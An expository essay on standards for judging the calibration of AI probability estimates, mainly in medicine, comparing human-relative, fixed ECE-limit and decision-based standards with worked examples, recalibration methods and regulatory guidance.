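Researchers have proposed rules for avoiding such problems in human baselines, the human results that testers compare AI against. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and the AI the same items, or at least items matched for difficulty. It also advises trying out the test on a few people first, presenting the items in random order, preventing fatigue or poor equipment from holding people back, and not using members of the research team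 as participants. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that people and the AI should have the same instructions, answer format and tools.

Testers also need to say who the human participants were. Cowley and colleagues criticize a claim that an image classifier had exceeded human performance, because the comparison used only one person. They want researchers to report how many people took part, how expert they were and how much their results varied. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for similar details, including how testers recruited participants and what resources participants could use. A developer that has no human baseline should explain why.

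Which people to compare AI with depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because it aims to compare AI with people in general. We couldn't use that sample to judge whether an AI is as well calibrated as a cardiologist.

To measure calibration, testers also have to get the AI and the experts to state their confidence as probabilities, group those probabilities in the same way for both, and report calibration separately from accuracy, and they need enough cases. If an AI and a doctor each make 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence, and both are perfectly calibrated, the shares they get right will typically differ by nearly 6 percentage points through chance alone, assuming their errors are independent. Reducing that difference to 2 points takes about 800 diagnoses each.

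An AI can easily pass a small test if the only requirement is that it show no statistically significant difference from human experts. Takita and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between AI and non-expert physicians, but their margin of error included the AI being about 15 percentage points less accurate or 15 points more accurate. A hospital should decide before testing how much worse the AI may be, then collect enough cases to rule out a larger gap.

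Repeated attempts also make passing easier. Developers can enter new systems on ForecastBench every two weeks, while the superforecasters took part once. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent objects that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 inadequate systems each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

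Perfectly matched conditions can defeat the purpose of the comparison, however. Giving a doctor and an AI the same written summary fairly tests which makes better use of it. But a doctor who would normally examine the patient then has less information than usual, so her results no longer show what the patient would get without the AI. To test the human-relative argument, a hospital should have its doctors judge real patients in the usual way and have the AI judge the same patients from whatever information it will have in practice.

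### Lower or higher than the human level

Some philosophers and many members of the public reject the idea that AI should meet the same standard as people, for opposite reasons. Mainz and colleagues argue that it can be right to use a medical AI that is less accurate than the doctor it replaces. One reason is that if the AI is much cheaper, a hospital can spend the savings on other patients and produce more health overall. They cite a study estimating that AI screening for diabetic eye disease could save Singapore about $15 million a year by 2050, although in that case the AI was no less accurate.

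Mainz and colleagues accept limits on this argument. The savings must do more good than the lost accuracy does harm, and an AI no better than a coin toss isn't worth using at any price. They also consider a hospital that uses a cheaper, slightly less accurate test for stomach cancer and spends the savings on treating broken ankles. Someone who cares only about total welfare should approve if this increases it. Many other philosophers would object that small benefits to many people can't justify a grave risk to a few. The argument is least open to objection when the hospital gives up some accuracy on minor illnesses to improve the care of serious ones.

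Their other reason is speed. The risk of dying from sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, rises by roughly 8% with every hour that treatment is delayed, and a system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before doctors would see the signs. In an invented example, doctors get 90 of 100 diagnoses right. Five patients die because the doctors missed their sepsis, and ten more die because the doctors caught it too late. An AI gets only 80 right and misses ten cases, but it catches the others in time, so at most ten patients die instead of 15. Mainz and colleagues say that speed can outweigh accuracy when delay is very dangerous and unnecessary treatment does little harm.

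It isn't clear that this is a lower standard. The AI in the example leads to fewer deaths than the doctors do, so it easily meets the requirement of leaving people no worse off. The example shows that a tool can meet this requirement without matching experts on a particular score.

Surveys have found that people want AI to do better than humans. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. The questionnaire described three situations, including one in which a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer, and gave the current human performance. Respondents said how many mistakes they would allow an AI to make.

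| Chest pain | Emergencies referred, out of 100 | Unnecessary referrals, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's current performance | 84 | 66 |
| Physicians' minimum standard for AI | 95 | 50 |
| Public's minimum standard for AI | 100 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded more of AI than of people in the other two situations, which involved sore throats and heart tracings. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the members of the public who were contacted replied, so the results may not represent either group well. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a much smaller and less formal poll, in which 44 staff of a Danish radiology department would accept errors in 11.3% of knee arthritis reports written by people but only 6.8% of those written by an AI. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian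 dermatologists surveyed wanted an AI's error rate to match that of the best dermatologist.

These answers show what people would accept, not necessarily what would be best for them. The Swedish respondents could ask for both fewer missed emergencies and fewer unnecessary referrals, although for any given AI, reducing one usually increases the other. Arvidsson told the University of Gothenburg that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it only has to call everyone sick. A patient who insists on an AI that misses nothing may end up with the nurse, who misses 16 emergencies in 100. Still, demanding fewer mistakes from AI isn't necessarily a prejudice, because someone may have reason to worry that an AI will repeat its mistakes across a whole country.

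### From accuracy to calibration

Both sides of this dispute argue about accuracy, and their arguments only partly apply to calibration. The argument from cost is weaker here because, while making an AI more accurate may take new data or a better model, a hospital can often reduce miscalibration by recalibrating the AI's probabilities against past cases, which is usually much cheaper. An AI's low price therefore does little to justify leaving it overconfident.

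Speed doesn't justify overconfidence either. An early warning rests on less evidence, so it will be wrong more often, but its stated probability can reflect that. A system might give a 30% chance of sepsis five hours before a doctor could be nearly certain. Mainz and colleagues' example supports using an AI with lower resolution than a doctor, but it doesn't support using a miscalibrated one.

The Swedish survey doesn't measure how well calibrated people want AI to be. Missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals depend on which patients the AI refers, and an AI that overstates every risk can still refer the right patients if its threshold for referral is high enough to compensate. The respondents might not care about the overstatement if the AI only makes referrals, but they might care a great deal if it also tells patients their risk.

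The human-relative standard is least convincing where the experts are badly calibrated. In Morgan's pneumonia scenario, an AI that gives the patient an 80% chance of having the disease matches the typical practitioner, even though the evidence supports a far lower figure. English courts have faced a similar problem in judging doctors. As Berz explains, *Bolam* (1957) protected doctors who followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so doctors can't defend an unreasonable practice just by showing that other doctors follow it.

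A defender of the human-relative standard can reply that it is only a minimum. If a doctor is the only alternative, a patient who hears 80% from an AI is no worse off than one who hears it from the doctor. But if the hospital could easily correct the AI's figure, the patient is worse off than she would be with the corrected AI.

A standard set by human experts can be too strict where the experts are very well calibrated. An AI whose rain forecasts were one or two percentage points further off than the National Weather Service's would fail, even if no farmer would ever act differently because of the error.

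## Setting one fixed standard for every use

A regulator could ignore the experts and set one limit on calibration error for every AI system, whatever people use it for. Petrol pumps already work this way, since a pump has to deliver a full litre whether the driver is going to work or to the hospital. The argument for a fixed standard has four premises:

1. A stated probability is a claim about frequency. "80%" means that such things happen about 80% of the time, and that is true or false no matter who reads it.
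2. People who use the same probability have different things at stake, and the developer can't know what they are.
3. Anyone can safely act on a calibrated probability as if it were the true one.
4. Developers can correct an AI cheaply by recalibrating it, so the poor record of human experts is no excuse.

Every AI that states probabilities should therefore keep its calibration error under the same small limit.

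### Why calibrated probabilities are safe to act on

The third premise is a theorem. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) introduces it with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose her loss is 0.1 if she carries it on a dry day and 0.9 if she is caught in the rain without it. If the chance of rain is *p*, her expected loss is 0.1(1 − *p*) with the umbrella and 0.9*p* without it, so she should carry it whenever *p* is at least 10%. Someone planning a garden party has different losses and a different threshold. Neither has a perfect forecast, so it isn't obvious that they should apply their thresholds to the forecast they have.

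The theorem shows that people who use a calibrated forecast should choose whatever action would be best if the stated probability were true. No other rule based on that probability alone does better on average.

To prove it, take all the cases in which the forecaster states some probability *v*. Let *u*(*a*, 1) be the payoff from action *a* if the event happens and *u*(*a*, 0) the payoff if it doesn't. Because the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens in a share *v* of these cases, so taking action *a* in all of them pays an average of

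*v* × *u*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *v*) × *u*(*a*, 0)

Someone who believed *v* would calculate this same figure, so the action that looks best to her is the best one for these cases as a group. A rule that uses only the stated probability treats all these cases the same way, so it can't beat that action. The same reasoning applies to every other value of *v*, which completes the proof.

Conversely, if a forecaster is miscalibrated, someone loses by trusting it. Suppose a person names a number *a* and receives 1 − (*a* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If she trusts the forecaster, she names its stated probability. When that probability is 20 percentage points off the actual rate, she earns 0.2² = 0.04 less on average than she would have by naming the actual rate.

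*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and adds another, "no surprises", that users get the average result they expected. A clinic with 200 patients at a stated risk of 20% can plan for about 40 of them to have the disease.

These guarantees have limits. A doctor who can see that a patient is grey and sweating has information that the stated probability leaves out, and may do better by overriding it. Simeone also stresses that the guarantee holds on average, not in each case.

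Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, but the theorem has a version for small errors. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, Gopalan and Hu show that nobody loses more than twice the ECE by trusting the stated probabilities instead of corrected ones. This loss is called calibration decision loss. An ECE limit of 0.02 would cap every user's average loss at 0.04, even for users the developer doesn't know about, which is a good reason to have a single standard. But 0.04 is 4% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, which is trivial when deciding whether to carry an umbrella and a great deal when the worst outcome is death.

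*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what happens when doctors apply one threshold to a miscalibrated model. Researchers tested QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, on 2 million British patients. The models were almost equally good at separating patients who became ill from those who didn't, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overstated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

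### How recalibration works

To recalibrate an AI, a developer or hospital first collects cases that have known outcomes and were not in the AI's training data. It compares the AI's stated probabilities with those outcomes, finds a rule for adjusting the probabilities to match how often the events happened, and tests the rule on further cases. It then applies the rule to every new probability before anyone sees it.

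Suppose an AI makes 800 diagnoses, 200 at each of four confidence levels. The last three columns show what different rules would replace its probabilities with.

| AI states | Right, out of 200 | Binning | Isotonic regression | Odds to the power 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 110 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 128 | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| 80% | 124 | 62% | 63% | 67% |
| 90% | 150 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

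Binning replaces each probability with the share of diagnoses in its group that proved right. Here it ranks the AI's 80% diagnoses below its 70% ones, probably by chance. Isotonic regression never reverses the AI's order, because it merges two neighboring groups when the higher one does worse. Here both groups get 252 out of 400, or 63%.

The last column uses temperature scaling, the formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian analysts' forecasts. It raises the odds to a power, which is below 1 here because the AI is overconfident, so a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Platt scaling also multiplies the odds by a constant, which corrects probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. With few cases, a formula is safer than binning because it has only one or two numbers to estimate. With many cases, binning and isotonic regression can correct errors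 that don't follow a formula.

Binning always brings the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero on the cases used to fit it, so only a test on new cases can measure how well it works.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, isotonic regression and a common form of binning do nearly as well as the best correction from a broad class that preserves the order of predictions, under every proper scoring rule at once. One correction can therefore serve users with very different stakes, as a fixed standard requires. Recalibrating a model is also far easier than retraining doctors, for whom feedback on their diagnoses has had mixed results.

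In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to recalibrating a model before finding out why it is miscalibrated. In their example, Hospital A builds a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery, and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The model was miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B's methods are the unusual ones, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the recalibrated model will soon be worse even at Hospital B.

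They criticize Van Calster and colleagues, among others, for recommending that researchers consider updating a model whenever it is poorly calibrated. They also doubt that every hospital can run its own checks. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration once someone has looked for the cause. They show that recalibrating takes more work than the arithmetic suggests, because looking for the cause requires expertise and good data. But their argument doesn't justify a hospital giving patients figures it knows are wrong. A temporary local correction seems better, unless the hospital is about to change its methods.

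### Stating the average risk every time

An AI that gives every patient the average risk can pass even the strictest calibration test. The theorem still applies to it but guarantees very little, because a doctor who relies on the same number for every patient will treat either all of them or none.

Supporters of a fixed standard can respond by also requiring a minimum level of resolution, but it is hard to choose one that suits every subject. Even if the Weather Channel's nine-day rain forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, they would have had little resolution and would have failed a minimum suited to next-day forecasts. Siegert's test, that resolution should exceed miscalibration, avoids this problem, but an AI with almost no miscalibration could pass it with very little resolution.

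A better requirement is that the AI's resolution at least match that of the best practical alternative, such as an existing model or a doctor. This brings back the comparison with experts for half of the test, which is a reasonable compromise because recalibration can fix an AI's miscalibration but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

### How many cases a check needs

Nobody can verify that an AI is perfectly calibrated. If an AI states a probability *p*, the number of cases needed to check it to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is about

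*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

A 90% claim with a margin of 5 percentage points needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140 cases. A margin of 1 point needs about 3,460. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and no number of cases brings it to zero. These figures apply only to claims stated at 90%. A 50% claim needs about 380 cases for a margin of 5 points. The formula also requires the cases to be independent. Patients who catch the same infection in the same ward are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated patients.

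A regulator can reasonably require only enough evidence to rule out an error above some limit, but someone must choose that limit. A limit in percentage points is far too lenient for rare diseases. The practitioners in Morgan's survey typically overestimated the chance of breast cancer before a mammogram about twentyfold, but they were less than 5 points off, so an AI that gave the same estimates would pass a 5-point limit. A limit based on ratios would catch this error, but it needs much more data. Measuring a risk of 0.3% to within a tenth of a point takes data from about 11,500 women.

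### Problems with a limit on ECE

Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster whose ECE jumps when its forecasts change by only 0.1 percentage points. The event happens in half of all cases, and the forecaster says 50% every time, so the ECE is zero. If it instead says 50.1% for the cases where the event happens and 49.9% for the rest, the observed frequencies for those two forecasts are 100% and 0%. Each forecast is then off by 49.9 points, so the ECE is 0.499.

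If a tester sorts probabilities into groups of equal width, the expected calibration error (ECE) can depend on whether the number of groups is odd or even. Suppose a forecaster gives half of the events a 49.9% chance and none of them happen, and gives the other half a 50.1% chance and all of them happen. With an odd number of groups, both probabilities fall in the middle group, where their errors cancel and the ECE is zero. With an even number, a boundary at 50% separates them and the ECE is 0.499.

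The jump is only partly a measurement error, because the changed forecasts contain a perfect signal. Anyone with a few past cases could recalibrate them and always be right. But a limit on ECE would fail these forecasts and pass those of a forecaster who knows nothing.

Relatedly, Gopalan and colleagues point out that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate the ungrouped ECE of an AI that can state any probability, because each probability may come up only once.

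One alternative is smooth calibration error, which treats nearly equal probabilities as nearly the same. If an AI's probabilities move by 0.1 on average, this measure can change by at most 0.2. But it gives users weaker protection. Gopalan and Hu report that a smooth error of size ε only limits a user's loss to roughly √ε, so an error of 0.01 could mean a loss of around 0.1. Some of these guarantees cover only users who add some randomness to their decisions. They conclude that no existing measure does all four things one would want: protect decision makers, need little data, ignore tiny changes and work for questions with more than two outcomes.

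A simpler remedy is to have the AI state probabilities only in fixed steps, as the National Weather Service does in tens of percentage points. The groups are then the same for everyone, and each contains many cases. Users lose some detail, but few people would act differently on 83% than on 80%.

Developers could also exploit a limit on average error. Suppose the limit on ECE is 0.02, doctors prescribe a drug whenever the predicted risk is at least 70%, and the developer earns money from each prescription. Suppose also that one patient in ten has a true risk of 50%. If the AI predicts 70% for these patients and the true risk for everyone else, its ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. It meets the limit, but doctors wrongly prescribe the drug to a tenth of all patients.

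*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how a developer with its own interests would best use such an allowance. When the developer's gain depends only on how users respond to the prediction, its best strategy is to overstate high risks, understate low ones and stay perfectly calibrated in between. A regulator could prevent the largest misstatements by limiting the gap at each stated probability instead of the average gap. The AI in the example would then fail by a wide margin. This check needs more data, though, especially for probabilities the AI rarely states.

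### Groups of patients and changing cases

An AI can look well calibrated overall but be poorly calibrated for one group, like the imaginary AI that always stated 80% confidence but was right for only 30 of the 100 patients in a minority group. Gopalan and Hu discuss a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires an AI to be calibrated within each of many groups that may overlap, such as women, people over 70 and people with diabetes.

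Multicalibration also makes it harder for an AI to pass by giving everyone the average risk. If diabetics have twice the average risk, that AI is miscalibrated for diabetics. If the set of groups is rich enough, an AI that passes must also predict well.

The drawback is again the amount of data needed. Checking ten levels of confidence in each of twenty groups, with 140 cases for each of the 200 combinations, takes 28,000 cases if the groups don't overlap. Some hospitals can do part of this. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes tests of a model in use across a large American health system, with separate checks by race, gender, hospital, type of hospital and who paid for the care. Nobody can check every group, so a regulator has to decide which ones matter most.

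An AI can also meet the standard and then become miscalibrated when its cases change. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting blocked heart arteries in people with chest pain, built from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the odds it gave were nearly three times too high overall, so a stated risk of 80% corresponded to a real risk of roughly 59%. Its estimates were also too extreme. The overestimate would have been hard to predict, because the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the original data (31%), which would normally lead a model to understate the risk. Re-estimating the model with the Innsbruck data improved its calibration.

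Changes in medical practice can have the same effect. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a prostate cancer calculator that understated risk, perhaps because doctors had switched from taking six tissue samples to twelve and so found more cancers. The calculator also came from a trial that asked every man about cancer in his family, whereas ordinary records may mention only serious cases. A family history in those records therefore signals a higher risk than one reported in the trial.

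A fixed standard can account for this if a pass applies only to a particular setting and expires unless someone keeps checking the AI's calibration there. But then the AI has no single calibration error that a regulator can approve permanently. The same limit can apply everywhere, but each place that uses the AI has to show that the AI meets it there.

### Four levels of calibration

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) ranks four levels of calibration for models that predict patients' risks. A model that reaches one level also meets the levels below it. A regulator could adopt any of the four as a fixed standard.

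| Level | What has to be true | Usual way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average stated risk equals the overall rate | Multiply all the odds by one number |
| Weak | Risks are also neither too extreme nor too moderate in general | Platt scaling |
| Moderate | Of the patients given a 25% risk, 25% have the disease, and so on for every stated risk | Re-estimate the model, or use a flexible correction with plenty of cases |
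| Strong | The risk is right for every combination of the characteristics the model uses | None in practice |

Mean calibration is too low a standard, because a model can meet it while assigning a 10% risk to patients whose risk is 30% and a 30% risk to an equal number whose risk is 10%. Weak calibration rules this out, but models built with standard statistical methods are automatically weakly calibrated on the data used to build them, so a developer's figures from those data don't show whether the model is calibrated for other patients. A weakly calibrated model can also lead to worse decisions than treating everyone or no one.

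Moderate calibration is what most people mean by calibration, and it is the level the theorem requires. Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are never worse on average than treating everyone or treating no one. The theorem implies this too, because a doctor could follow either policy whatever the stated risk. To check moderate calibration, Van Calster and colleagues recommend data on at least 200 patients who have the disease and 200 who don't. If the disease affects 1% of patients, that requires about 20,000 patients. Half as many are enough to check weak calibration.

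Strong calibration would be better for individual patients, but the researchers call it utopian. They simulated a model that used four characteristics, each with three possible values, giving 81 kinds of patient. Even with the right type of model, 10,000 patients to build it and another 10,000 to test it, the predicted and observed rates for the 81 kinds didn't match. They matched almost perfectly only with 10 million patients at each stage. Requiring strong calibration could also encourage developers to build complicated models that fit the quirks of their data.

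A model that always states the average risk can meet even strong calibration, because strong calibration covers only the characteristics the model uses. A model that uses none treats all patients as the same kind, so it has only one risk to get right. Moderate calibration is therefore the most sensible of the four for a fixed standard, but it still needs a separate requirement on resolution.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

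Researchers check the calibration of medical models far less often than they check how well the models separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients, according to the reviews that Van Calster and colleagues cite. Guidelines have tried to change this. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the main guidance on reporting clinical prediction models, including those that use AI. Its glossary, which *Interpretable machine learning analysis of the impact of tranexamic acid* reproduces, defines calibration as agreement between observed outcomes and the model's estimates, and recommends assessing it with a graph and a smoothed curve. The definition sets no maximum error, and because the guideline covers what researchers report, a paper can comply even if its model is very poorly calibrated.

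The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. In the section on labelling, it recommends that developers describe their devices' performance, and suggests measures such as sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive results that are correct. It also recommends giving margins of error and results by sex, age, race, disease severity and hospital. The section doesn't list calibration among the measures or set a pass mark. Instead, the FDA asks developers to describe the performance criteria they chose in advance. It also recommends that the labelling explain what the device's output means. For a device that reports an 80% risk, that explanation could include how often such patients turn out to have the disease, but the section doesn't call for this.

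The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority of two lists. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to issue guidance on AI and other topics in the 2027 fiscal year.

The rules for generative AI, such as chatbots that give medical advice, are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking advice on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

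## Setting the standard by the decision

A hospital could also judge an AI's calibration by the decisions people make with it. On this view, an error matters only if it leads someone to do the wrong thing. The argument for this decision-relative standard has four premises:

1. People want a probability because they have to decide something, such as whether to treat a patient.
2. The costs and benefits set a threshold, above which acting is better than not acting.
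3. An error that leaves the stated probability on the same side of the threshold doesn't change what people do.
4. An error that moves it across the threshold does, and anyone who knows the costs and benefits can calculate the harm.

An AI is therefore calibrated well enough for a decision if people who act on its stated probabilities do nearly as well as they would with corrected ones. (The argument assumes that they do act on the number, which a later section examines.)

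### The decision threshold

Suppose that treating a sick patient gains *B*, compared with leaving her untreated, and that treating a healthy one costs *C* in side effects and expense. If a patient has a probability *p* of being sick, treating her gains an average of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive when *p* is greater than

*t* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is four times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold for treatment is a 20% probability of disease. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

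Because the threshold depends on the consequences, it can be right to act on an unlikely diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who examines a patient's photograph of a skin condition. Psoriasis may be the most likely explanation, but the doctor may still do better to follow up as if it were melanoma, because delay would be so harmful if the patient had melanoma. Counting how often the doctor's action matched the final diagnosis would make this sensible choice look like a mistake.

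The average gain from treating a patient can also be written as (*B* + *C*)(*p* − *t*), where *p* is the real risk. The harm from a wrong decision therefore depends on how far the real risk is from the threshold, not on the size of the error in the stated risk. With a threshold of 20%, stating 90% for patients whose real risk is 25% does no harm, because they should be treated anyway. If their real risk is 5%, stating 21% does as much harm as stating 95%.

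### The same patients under three standards

Imagine that an AI and a doctor each estimate the risk of a disease for the same 1,000 patients, of whom 155 are sick.

| | Stated risk | Patients | Sick | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| AI | 30% | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| AI | 5% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Doctor | 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Doctor | 60% | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Doctor | 10% | 700 | 25 | 3.6% |

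The AI is wrong about only one group, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. The doctor overstates the risk in every group and has an ECE of 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.064 = 0.125. The AI therefore meets the standard if the limit is this doctor's ECE, but fails if the limit is fixed at 0.05.

Now suppose *B* is 4 and *C* is 1, so the threshold is 20%. A hospital that acts on the AI's figures treats the 500 patients with a stated risk of 90% or 30%. Of these, 130 are sick and 370 are healthy, so the total gain is 130 × 4 − 370 × 1 = 150. A hospital that acts on the doctor's figures treats 300 patients, of whom 130 are sick and 170 are healthy, and gains 350. The doctor's errors are harmless here because none of them moves a patient across the threshold. The AI's one error moves 400 patients with a real risk of 10% above it, so they get treatment they shouldn't have.

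If the hospital recalibrates the AI by replacing 30% with 10%, it treats only the 100 patients in the top group and also gains 90 × 4 − 10 × 1 = 350.

With a different drug, for which *B* and *C* are both 1, the threshold is 50% and the order reverses. The AI's error no longer crosses the threshold, but the doctor's does, because the doctor estimates a 60% risk for patients whose real risk is 35%.

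| Total gain from acting on | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's figures | 150 | 80 |
| The AI's figures, recalibrated | 350 | 80 |
| The doctor's figures | 350 | −40 |
| The doctor's figures, recalibrated | 350 | 20 |

The hospital would approve the AI for the 20% decision under the human-relative standard, even though the AI does much worse than the doctor there. If the hospital used the fixed limit instead, it would reject the AI for the 50% decision, where correcting the AI's probabilities would gain nothing.

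But an AI can be useless even if the hospital loses nothing to miscalibration. If an AI gave every patient the average risk of 15.5%, a hospital with a 20% threshold would treat no one and gain nothing, whereas it would gain 150 by acting on the miscalibrated AI. A sensible decision-relative standard therefore also compares the hospital's total gain with what it could gain without the AI.

### Decision curves

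Medical researchers often compare models at many thresholds at once, using a method called decision curve analysis that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at each threshold *t*:

net benefit = (sick patients treated − healthy patients treated × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / all patients

The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *C*/*B*, so multiplying the number of unnecessary treatments by it gives the number of useful ones they cancel out. At a threshold of 20%, the fraction is 0.25, so four unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one. The AI's net benefit is (130 − 370 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.0375, which means it does as much good as treating 37.5 sick patients in every thousand and no healthy ones. The doctor's net benefit is 0.0875.

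The graph also includes a curve for treating everyone and a line at zero for treating no one, because a model that can't beat both of these isn't worth using. For the imaginary AI and doctor, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Threshold | Better figures to act on |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | No difference, since both lead to treating everyone |
| 5% to 10% | The AI's |
| 10% to 30% | The doctor's |
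| 30% to 90% | The AI's |
| Above 90% | No difference, since both lead to treating no one |

Between about 26% and 30%, acting on the AI's figures is worse than treating no one. The same is true of acting on the doctor's figures between about 43% and 90%.

Recalibrating both sets of figures removes these losses, but neither the doctor nor the AI is then better for every decision. The recalibrated doctor does better at thresholds from about 4% to 20%, and the recalibrated AI does better from 20% to 90%. The AI is better at identifying patients who are almost certainly sick, and the doctor those who are almost certainly healthy. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one calibrated source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. In many pairs, including this one, neither source meets that condition.

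Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, extend Blackwell's comparison to miscalibrated forecasters. They measure the most anyone could gain, on any decision of a standard size, by acting on one forecaster's predictions instead of another's. They measure this separately in each direction, so the AI can have a large advantage over the doctor for one decision while the doctor has a large advantage for another.

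They also found that recalibration can make forecasts less useful. When they applied six common methods to language models' forecasts of the weather and the price of Bitcoin, several methods often reduced the forecasts' value for some decision even while reducing the ECE. For example, suppose a hospital recalibrates the imaginary AI using few past cases, so it puts the 90% and 30% patients in one group. Of these 500 patients, 130 are sick, so the hospital gives all 500 a risk of 26%. The ECE falls from 0.08 to zero, but the hospital now treats no one at the 50% threshold, and its gain falls from 80 to zero.

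### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the harm from miscalibration in two steps. The first is to find the loss for a single decision, which is the average amount people would gain by acting on the actual rates instead of the stated probabilities. At the 20% threshold, the AI's loss is (350 − 150)/1,000 = 0.2 per patient, and the doctor's is zero. At the 50% threshold, the AI's loss is zero and the doctor's is 0.06.

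A developer who doesn't know what decisions people will make can look at the worst case. Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss as the largest loss from any decision whose payoffs run from 0 to 1. The range is fixed only to make decisions comparable, since multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the loss by ten.

ECE is a poor guide to this loss because it counts every error, even those that change no one's decision. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.20. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change what she does. Someone with a threshold of 30% would lose, because she would carry an umbrella on days with a 40% forecast, when the real chance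 is 20%.

Besides the upper limit of twice the ECE, which supporters of a fixed standard rely on, Hu and Wu prove a lower limit, the square of the ECE. For an ECE of 0.05, the loss can therefore be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.10. Gopalan and Hu give an example at each end of the range:

- A forecaster always states 50% for something that happens 55% of the time. A person who has to guess whether it will happen, and earns 1 for a correct guess, sees no reason to prefer either answer. If she guesses "no", she is right 45% of the time, when she could have been right 55% of the time. Her loss is 0.10.
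- A forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 100%, and every one is five points too high. Whatever threshold someone uses, the error changes her decision only when the forecast is less than five points above it, which is about one case in 19. Even then the real probability is close to the threshold, so choosing wrongly costs little. Her loss is at most about 0.0026.

The two forecasters have the same ECE, but the first one's worst-case loss is about 38 times as large as the second's. A limit on ECE strict enough to protect people from the first forecaster would also exclude the second, which is nearly harmless.

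The two measures can even rank the AI and the doctor in opposite orders. The AI's worst case is a threshold just under 30%, where all 400 patients in its miscalibrated group get treatment. If *B* is 7 and *C* is just under 3, the loss is almost 0.8 per patient. Dividing by 7, the largest amount at stake for any one patient, gives about 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1. A formula from Hu and Wu shows that the doctor's worst-case loss is at most 0.10 on the same scale. The doctor therefore has the lower calibration decision loss, despite having the higher ECE.

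### Scoring AI on whether to answer

Someone who asks a chatbot a question often only has to decide whether to rely on the answer. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this decision, the Behavioral Alignment Score. For each threshold *t*, the model answers if its confidence is at least *t* and abstains otherwise. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining scores 0. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

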